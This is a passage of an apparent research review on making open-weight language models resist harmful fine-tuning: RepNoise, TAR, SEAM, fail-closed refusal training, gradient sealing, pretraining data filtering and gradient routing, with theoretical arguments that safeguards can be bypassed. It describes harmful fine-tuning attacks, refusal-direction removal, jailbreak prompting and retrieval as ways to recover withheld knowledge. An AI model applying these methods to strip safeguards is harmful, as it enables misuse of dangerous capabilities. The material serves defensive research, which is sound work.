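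Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by training it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates, which set the size of each update. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score before attack | Range of scores after the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.74 |
| With extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| With RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

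In the middle row, training the model to refuse 10,000 harmful questions gave no protection, which suggests that more safety training of the usual kind would not help. RepNoise also held when the attacker used kinds of harm that the researchers had left out of the defence. It lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about one point, and the model learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did.

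The protection depends on the early layers. When the researchers left roughly the first ten layers out of the defence, the attacked model scored about 0.73, as if it had no protection. This resembles the argument that refusals are shallow, though depth here means layers of the network rather than positions in the answer.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise. Harmful questions from a different collection can also defeat it, even when they cover similar subjects. This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, because the attacker chooses the data.

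### A look-ahead loss in numbers

Look-ahead methods address the attacker's training more directly, by simulating it. A model with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show how this works. Suppose that its harmful loss is

L_h = 4 − uv

over the small range of values used here, and that the released model would have u = 1 and v = 2. Its harmful loss is then 2.

The simulated attacker takes one step. The gradient of L_h, its slope with respect to each weight, is (−v, −u), or (−2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the attacker subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weights and reaches u = 1.2 and v = 2.1. This lowers the harmful loss by 0.52, to 4 − 2.52 = 1.48.

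Booster, one of the fifteen methods, penalises this drop. In simplified form:

R = L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)

With λ = 2, the penalty is 1.04. To reduce it, the defender needs to know how R depends on the original weights. In this example

R = 0.1(u² + v²) + 0.01uv

and its gradient at the starting point is (0.22, 0.41). A defender with a step size of 0.5 multiplies the gradient by 0.5 and by λ, which leaves it unchanged, and subtracts it. The weights become u = 0.78 and v = 1.59.

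The harmful loss has risen from 2 to 2.76, and the same simulated attack would now lower it by only 0.33. In a real method, the update also depends on the alignment loss, which would counteract the shrinking of u and v if smaller values made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The real attacker can take more than one step. Three steps from the defended weights bring the harmful loss to 1.60, and a fourth brings it to 1.06. The undefended model reached 1.48 in one step, so the defender's update makes the attacker take four steps instead of one to get the loss that low. Each step lowers the loss more than the last, because the slope gets steeper as u and v grow. A developer who wants a longer delay has to repeat the defender's update many times or simulate a longer attack.

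### Training against simulated fine-tuning

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) does both. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with a safeguard that need not resist tampering. For instance, to restrict knowledge of biological weapons, they first train the model to produce random activations on text about the subject. They then run two nested loops.

The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps on the material that the developer wants to restrict. The outer loop plays the defender. It checks the weights at points along the simulated attack, works out how to make the attack less successful, and updates the original weights accordingly. It then discards the attacked weights, and the next round starts from the updated model. The experiments on dangerous knowledge used 750 rounds. The outer loop minimises

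λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when a simulated attack has succeeded, and it is averaged over the simulated attacks. L_retain is high when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or when its activations on that text move away from their earlier values. The two λ's set how much each loss counts.

In the two-weight example, we could calculate exactly how the attacked weights depended on the original ones. That would take far too much computation for billions of weights and 64 steps, so TAR instead calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each one.

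The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's loss directly, the model learned to make the loss spike for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Maximising the attacked model's uncertainty about the next word worked better, and eventually blocked the attack's progress across all 64 steps.

The tests used Llama 3 8B and multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on these questions. The biology model faced 26 fine-tuning attacks, and the other two models faced 24. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated attacks.

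| Restricted subject | Score without TAR | Score with TAR | Average after attacks on TAR | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The same attacks brought a model treated with RMU, an earlier method for removing biology knowledge, back to 64.9%. TAR is therefore much more resistant than earlier methods, but it also lowers scores on unrelated knowledge much more, by an average of 10.6 points. Few companies would accept that loss in a model that has to compete with unprotected ones.

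The case for TAR rests on its results in restricting knowledge, because it did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 63.9% against the TAR model (the paper's text gives 61.7%). The quality of the model's conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

When TAR withstood an attack, the attack usually also damaged the model's knowledge of other subjects, so in practice this anchoring method is partly self-destructive. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that damage as the attacker's problem, but concede that it could also affect honest users whose training data happens to contain restricted material. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone did not cause such damage, and fine-tuning on economics raised the biology model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%.

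The results depend on which attacks the developer simulates. A two-stage fine-tuning attack brought the biology score back to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the inner loop, the score fell to 29.7%. TAR remained weaker against some methods that train only a small add-on to the model, and against some unfamiliar learning rates. At 1,000 steps, its resistance varied with the order of the attacker's data. A developer can fix such gaps one at a time, much as others do with jailbreaks, but only before releasing the weights.

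### Making harmful training ruin the model

Self-destruction starts from the view that a determined attacker will make progress whatever the developer does. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, present a coupling method called SEAM. Its loss has three parts:

loss = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

L_ul raises the model's loss on harmful answers, so that an attack needs more steps. L_up trains refusals, which also keeps the model stable while L_ul pushes against it. L_sd sets the trap:

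L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b)

Here g_a is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b is the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's step of size η subtracts η g_a from the weights. For a small step, this changes the loss on harmless tasks by about

−η × ‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(g_a, g_b)

where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. If the cosine is negative, the whole expression is positive, and every step that makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at everything else. SEAM's training pushes the cosine towards −1. Doing this exactly would be too expensive for a large model, so the method estimates the necessary correction by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

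The standard attack on Llama-2-7B used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps, with learning rates that varied tenfold. In the version below, the defender trained on seven categories of harm and the attacker used the rest. Each cell gives the harmfulness score, followed by the average score on four ability tests.

| Learning rate | Original model | With SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0%, 51.6% | 3.8%, 50.9% |
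| 0.00002 | 27.1%, 51.9% | 11.7%, 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5%, 50.2% | 1.5%, 47.7% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6%, 48.8% | 0.0%, 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5%, 48.9% | 0.0%, 26.6% |

The strongest attack left the protected model scoring close to chance on some tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. No attack in their main series met that standard, but the gentlest attack in the table narrowly did. A defense that needs a strong attack to trigger it may therefore fail to stop a weak one.

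An attacker could try to protect the model's abilities by mixing harmless examples into the harmful data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the original model reached 76.6% harmfulness, while the SEAM model reached 9.5% and kept its abilities. Here the defence worked by resisting the harmful data rather than by destroying the model. Wang and colleagues leave open how the defence would fare against an attack designed to teach the model one harmful task while preserving its other abilities, and they did not test SEAM on very large models.

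SEAM degrades the model for honest users much less than TAR does. The protected model scored less than a point below the original on ability before any attack, and it learned most harmless tasks about as well. If the trap keeps working, a developer could release such a model without making it noticeably worse.

### Several independent ways to refuse

Arditi and colleagues found that erasing one direction in a model's activations switches off most refusals. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) propose a way to address this weakness. They call such a model fail-open because it complies when one part of its safeguard breaks. They want models to fail closed, meaning that they keep refusing when part of the safeguard is gone.

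Their training first finds a direction that controls refusal. It then removes that direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it, so the model has to develop another way of refusing. The process repeats up to ten times, each time removing every direction found so far:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is the list of activations, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span all the refusal directions found so far. The product QQᵀh is the part of h that lies along those directions. Training keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

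In tests on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 1.6% of the time on average after the new method was applied, compared with about 28% against the original models. After latent adversarial training they succeeded 2.1% of the time, a difference that may be due to chance. The new method had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, which its models refused less often. It failed conspicuously against one jailbreak, a disguise that still worked 21.5% of the time on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

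The best evidence for the principle comes from removing the refusal directions. With all ten removed, Llama 3 8B answered only 1% of harmful requests. When Coalson and Hong removed only the latest direction in each round of training, instead of all the earlier ones together, the model answered 97% in the same test. Building independent pathways therefore seems to require blocking all the old ones together during training. But these tests used prompts and the removal of known directions. Fine-tuning can change every pathway at once, so the results don't establish that it would have to disable them one by one.

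### Sealing off an ability before anyone teaches it

The methods above mostly protect against the return of abilities the model already had. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also aim to stop a model from learning something new, such as private information that was never in its training data. Suppressing the model's current answers doesn't prevent this, because fine-tuning depends on the gradients that new examples produce.

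Their method uses a property of the units inside many language models. Each unit passes its input u through a function called SiLU:

SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u))

The slope of this function is 0.5 when u is 0 but only about −0.03 when u is −5. Training multiplies each correction by this slope, so a unit with a strongly negative input hardly learns.

The developer first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and notes which units' inputs rise most. Training then restarts from the original weights with an added seal loss:

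seal loss = average of max(0, u − τ)²

The average runs over the chosen units as they process the forbidden sample, and τ is a negative threshold. The loss is zero once u falls below τ. Other loss terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability.

Li and colleagues tested the method on facts about 20 invented authors whom the models had never encountered. The attacker trained the models on these facts for ten passes. The table gives the highest score for extracting the facts among attacked versions that kept at least 90% of their usefulness. The defender had different facts about the same authors in one column and the attacker's own data in the other.

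| Model | No defence | Sealed, different data | Sealed, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.1% | 27.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 86.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 66.1% | 59.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.1% |

The middle column is the realistic one, since a developer won't have the attacker's data, and there the two largest models gained nothing by this measure. The 3-billion-parameter model's strikingly low score also needs careful interpretation. After five passes, the attacker could extract about as much from it as from the undefended model, so the low score must come from attacked versions that fell below the usefulness threshold. The defence therefore works more by ruining the model when it is attacked than by blocking extraction.

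The method did better at keeping removed knowledge from coming back. After 125 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.1% on the dangerous biology questions, compared with 65.4% without a defence. But RMU did almost as well in the same test, at 34.8%, and the attack was much shorter than most of those in the TAR experiments. The seal was also partial in the model that Li and colleagues examined, reducing the average slope of the chosen units by only about a quarter. Gradient sealing has a clear mechanism, but so far the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for TAR or SEAM.

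### What each template assumes about the attacker

All of these methods set the protection before release, and the attacker chooses how to train the model afterwards. Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are released. Each method therefore relies on a guess about what the attacker will do.

| Template | Assumption about the attacker |
|---|---|
| Stable region | The attack changes the model no more than the disturbances in Δ did |
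| Information removal | The attacker's data resembles D_h and is not enough to rebuild what the defence removed |
| Look-ahead | The real attack is similar to the simulated one in length, data and settings, or close enough for the protection to carry over |
| Coupling | Harmful learning keeps damaging general ability as the weights change, and the attacker can't separate the two |

TAR resisted attacks almost eight times as long as the ones it simulated, which suggests that a guess about future attacks can be useful even if its details are wrong. Tamirisa and colleagues still expect attackers to get past such protection eventually, and they recommend it as a way to increase the effort needed to begin misusing a model.

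## The case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

Most hardening methods try to stop attackers from recovering dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned. A developer could instead leave the dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help on a subject it never learned about.

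If fine-tuning only adds a thin layer over a model's existing abilities, an attacker has to teach a dangerous subject to a model that never learned it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, which is another reason to act before pretraining ends.

Some developers already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering has been the preferred safeguard for biological models. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Several developers of language models say they filter too, but they have published little about what they remove or how well the filtering works.

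### A filter in two stages

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leaving out dangerous knowledge by training language models from scratch that differed only in their data. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they chose biology topics related to biological weapons but harmless enough to discuss openly.

The first stage of their filter flags any document that contains two or more of 6,178 keywords. To choose the keywords, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to list the specialised terms in 15,231 scientific papers on the restricted topics, then kept the terms that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology.

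In the second stage, a small classifier selects which flagged documents to remove. This stage is needed because the keyword list also flags many harmless documents. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the restricted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were restricted. With the classifier, a public notice about covering coughs that mentions pathogens, for example, can stay in the training data.

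O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two filters. The strong filter used only keywords and removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers estimated the compute for one training run as

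8.32 × parameters × tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

Building the most thorough version of the filter and running both stages on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as much.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested what the models knew. The standard multiple-choice test for this subject, WMDP-Bio, has a flaw: a model can score 46% without knowing the subject by always picking the longest answer. So the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

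| Model | Restricted biology, multiple choice | Restricted biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions and nearly all of it on the harder version. General ability hardly changed, although the filter discarded close to a tenth of the documents. However, the models had little restricted knowledge even without filtering. Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial model of similar size, scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge a filter would remove from a more capable model.

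### Teaching the missing knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers, including the papers the test questions came from. This was ten times as many steps as the longest attacks on TAR. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models finished below the unfiltered one. Circuit breakers, which reroute the activations for harmful text, gave far less protection. An unfiltered model with circuit breakers returned to roughly its original score after a small amount of the same training.

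The difference between the two methods was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on restricted biology did not rise. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models and not just suppressed.

EleutherAI claims that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, meaning that its score after tampering stays below the unfiltered model's. It doesn't claim that filtering makes a model robust, and it doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data. Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, went further in a University of Oxford announcement, saying that filtering left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even if someone trained it further. That overstates the result, because the filtered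 models did learn from the attack.

The supply of such data may matter more than the number of steps, since extra steps are easy to run. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and that a truly dangerous collection could be harder to make. In the 2026 version of the paper, they also attacked the models with 80,000 of the documents that the filter was most confident in removing. This attack worked less well than the one using expert-chosen papers, so collecting the withheld web text would not be an attacker's best option. They expect the gap to narrow for an attacker who has everything the filter removed.

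Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the explanation for these results. Their starting point is that a model trained without a dataset D carries no information about it:

I(D; θ) = 0

where θ stands for the weights. This doesn't determine how quickly further training would change the weights. They construct a simple model that carries no information about the forbidden task and still learns it in a single step.

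They then tested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance* with a much shorter attack of 293 updates. In some runs, they first made a low-compute change to the weights that altered how fast the model learned but not its answers. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model attacked | Accuracy on the attacker's training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
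| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Filtering gave a clear advantage without the change, but with it the filtered model caught up on the training questions. An unfiltered model could also be made to look as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering once this effect is accounted for.

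That claim is somewhat stronger than their figures support. On the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the filtered model still trailed by 6.0 points, down from 14.7. The scores also varied by several points between runs, and the attack was far shorter than the original one. Still, the experiment shows that a slow attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. Developers who rely on filtering should test it against attackers who prepare the model first.

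### Dangerous information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. An attacker who connects a filtered model to a search engine may therefore recover much of the missing knowledge without any training.

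Adding circuit breakers to filtered models helped, because they disrupt the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. These models resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. They also withstood attacks on their activations and prompts full of worked examples better than models with filtering alone. But circuit breakers are easy to remove with further training, and no combination tested withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the summary supplied.

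In defence of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little for someone who can find the right paper, because that person can read it without the model. This is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, where a novice may need help understanding and combining many papers. A filtered model can still use papers it is given, and this weakness could be useful in closed models, because a provider could connect the model to a database of restricted science only for users it trusts.

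Besides filtering, the researchers tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the restricted papers with false details and mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on restricted biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

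### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because an otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph, and models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore filter individual tokens. During training, the model gets no correction for its predictions of the forbidden tokens, and the stronger version also replaces those tokens with a blank marker so the model can't see them.

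They used medicine as the forbidden subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token filtering caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The token-filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging for their use at frontier scale.

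Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, keep the discarded documents and use them as negative examples. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss L on the text that the filter kept. After every 50 such steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on a sample of the removed text. In simplified form:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text)

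Here η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. They used c = 5 for most models and c = 3 for the largest.

The researchers again used medicine, and counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. With suppression, the attacker needed 3 times as many tokens as with filtering alone in a model with 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many in one with about a billion. The billion-parameter model's performance on general text barely changed, but it got worse at biology. On medical exam questions the advantage was smaller, and by the end of the attack the suppressed model scored no lower than one with token filtering.

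### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters depend on labels, and at the scale of pretraining many labels will be wrong. Another approach lets the model read the dangerous material but tries to store what it learns in a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. The method controls which weights each training example can change.

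Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a large general part and a small removable part, and treat three kinds of text differently:

| Text | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | The model uses all its weights, but only the removable part changes |
| Labelled safe | The developer switches off the removable part, and only the general part changes |
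| Unlabelled | Both parts work and change as usual |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because, once the removable part has begun to specialise in the dangerous subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part. In small models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forbidden knowledge, masking kept out more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Across models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled knowledge leaked into the general part in larger models.

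Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Compared with filtered models that had lost the same amount of biology knowledge, it kept more of its other knowledge, but it needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. It was no harder to retrain than a strictly filtered model. The method's main benefit is therefore that it removes the chosen knowledge more precisely, particularly when labels are poor.

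All this requires planning before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead tries to move dangerous knowledge after pretraining, in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The method adds new experts, trains the dangerous knowledge into them and then removes them. With masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on the dangerous-knowledge test after the new experts were removed, because masking did not affect the knowledge already in the original experts. The full method adds two mechanisms to draw that knowledge out, but it still needs a final clean-up step.

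### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

Distillation is another way to use a model that has already learned dangerous knowledge. The developer first suppresses the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, which leaves traces of it in the weights. They then train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new model should have neither the ability nor the traces.

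Lee and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) on language and arithmetic tasks, with three unlearning methods. Rathi and Radford report that the resulting models could match models trained only on harmless data. The arithmetic tests are useful because arithmetic is a skill rather than a collection of facts. But the student models had at most 500 million parameters, and the attacks on them lasted at most 500 steps. The student also trained for as many steps as the original, so a developer would in effect have to pretrain twice.

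The two studies that counted fine-tuning tokens show how much results depend on the test. The table shows how many tokens an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model. RMU is the earlier unlearning method that did poorly against fine-tuning in the TAR experiments.

| Study | Model size | Safeguard | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | RMU | 13 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Filtering out biology | 85 million |
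| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Token filtering | 0.23 million |
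| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

Filtering lasted for 85 million tokens in one study and for 100,000, about the length of a novel, in the other. The studies covered different subjects and used different training data, and Glarou and Jaggi gave their attacker the training settings that worked fastest against each model. Their measure may also overstate the attacker's success, since a model could learn to predict the style of medical papers before it learns the facts in them. The comparisons within each study are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Even so, the 100,000-token result casts doubt on any general claim that filtering lasts.

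### Facts, attitudes and skills

The main objection to filtering is that it suits facts but not attitudes or general skills. A model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, from far more than a few specialised documents, so no filter can remove all the text that teaches it.

Safety pretraining was partly an attempt to shape a model's attitudes toward harmful subjects. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues filter, label and rewrite harmful text. One of their rewriting prompts turns a passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The parent keeps the original ideas but explains why they are sensitive, and every line has to be safe even out of context. The model still learns that the subject exists and why to treat it carefully.

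Maini and colleagues found that, after safety fine-tuning, models trained on data with harmful text removed were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on everything. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of these models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. One had trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. Over 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant on average. The filtered model was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breakers protected both models. The experiment compared small models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, so it provides little evidence about whether rewriting harmful text works better than removing it.

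O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that the contrast with their biology results is due to a difference between knowledge and propensities. Knowledge, in their sense, is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a propensity, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, needs no exact information. This explanation fits both sets of experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

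Supporters can reply that filtering doesn't have to make a model refuse harmful requests. A model that would help with a biological weapon is much less dangerous if it has no knowledge of the subject, and developers can still train it to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering interferes with that training, and found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This answers the worry that a model needs knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it, at least for subjects as easy to recognise as medicine.

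The reply is weaker for programming. Finding a software flaw to repair takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit, so removing that knowledge would ruin the model for ordinary programmers. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter. Filtering would probably have done little about the Fable 5 bypass, which drew on skills that legitimate users wanted.

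More capable models may also be able to work out what was filtered from their training data. In an online discussion, one reader argued to O'Brien that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very intelligent, since a good grasp of chemistry and biology should let it fill the gaps. O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile his results and similar ones from Anthropic with negative results from OpenAI, and wants more research on how the effects of filtering change with scale. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, but their largest had 1.8 billion parameters, probably too few for it to infer much that it had never read.

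## The case that no safeguard inside the model can last

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) also lists a model's ability to rebuild withheld knowledge among the open problems in controlling what models can do. Sceptics expect every safeguard inside a model to fail eventually, whether it consists of trained refusals, hardened weights or missing knowledge. They would put more effort into controlling who uses the model and protecting the people and systems attackers are likely to target.

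### The attacker chooses last

A developer has to settle on a safeguard before releasing a model. The attacker can study the result, then pick a method and decide how much to spend on it. Let H(d, a) be the harm that follows when the developer uses defence d and the attacker uses attack a. A standard result in game theory is that

min over d of [max over a of H(d, a)] ≥ max over a of [min over d of H(d, a)]

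The left side is the harm when the attacker chooses second, and the right side is the harm when the developer does. Suppose there are two attacks and the developer can block only one. If the developer has to choose first, the attacker always succeeds by using the other attack, whereas a developer who could wait to see the attack would block it every time.

The provider of a closed model can patch it when a new attack appears, but the developer of an open-weight model has only one chance to build in safeguards, before release. Attackers can later use methods that nobody had invented at that time.

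Adversarial training and look-ahead hardening prepare a model for attacks by simulating them. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the strength of the simulated attacker limits the protection, and that small changes in an attack's settings can defeat it. For example, TAR did worse against attacks that used some learning rates it had not trained on.

Choosing last never hurts the attacker, but the inequality doesn't show how much it helps. In the example it decides the outcome, because the second attack takes no resources. If that attack took more resources than the attacker had, choosing last wouldn't help. Supporters of hardening can therefore accept the whole argument and reply that they only need to make every remaining attack require a lot of resources.

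### Proofs that an attack exists

Some sceptics believe that mathematics settles the matter. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The probability P that the model gives to a piece of text is a weighted mix of two components, an ill-behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. Before any prompt, P₋ has weight α. Safety training makes α very small but, by assumption, not zero.

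The main step of the proof is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

odds = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A prompt that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises these odds. The theorem assumes that the two components stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the second ratio by more than β on average. The odds then grow exponentially, and there is a prompt of

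(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] sentences

that makes the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved component, where ε sets how close the match is.

If log(1/α) is 20, which makes α about two in a billion, and β is 10, two sentences of prompt bring the odds of bad behaviour to about even, and a third brings them to about 22,000 to 1. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt needed by less than one sentence. Having the model write 100 answers and show only the best-behaved one would lengthen it by about half a sentence.

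In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, a few sentences were enough to change the model's behaviour, and a default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. But the main behaviour tested was disagreeableness, which is very different from helping with weapons. The researchers also took their prompts from a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave, which someone who can only send prompts to a closed model would not have.

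If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out relying on safety training that makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, unless the provider limits the length of prompts. It doesn't cover behaviour that training has removed completely, or systems that also have outside filters. It concerns a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge, so an ill-behaved component that never learned virology might comply with a request for help with a biological weapon and still be of little use.

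Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address the outside filters. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two prime numbers, p and q, to get n, picks a number r, and asks for the remainder when n divides r^(2^t). Anyone can find the answer by squaring r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder at each step. Cryptographers assume that there is no faster way without knowing p and q, even with many computers working at once. The creator knows both primes and can replace the exponent with a much smaller one:

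e = remainder when (p − 1)(q − 1) divides 2^t

If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77. The solver has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The creator divides 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and needs only 2⁴, which is also 16. With realistic numbers, the solver would need a great many squarings.

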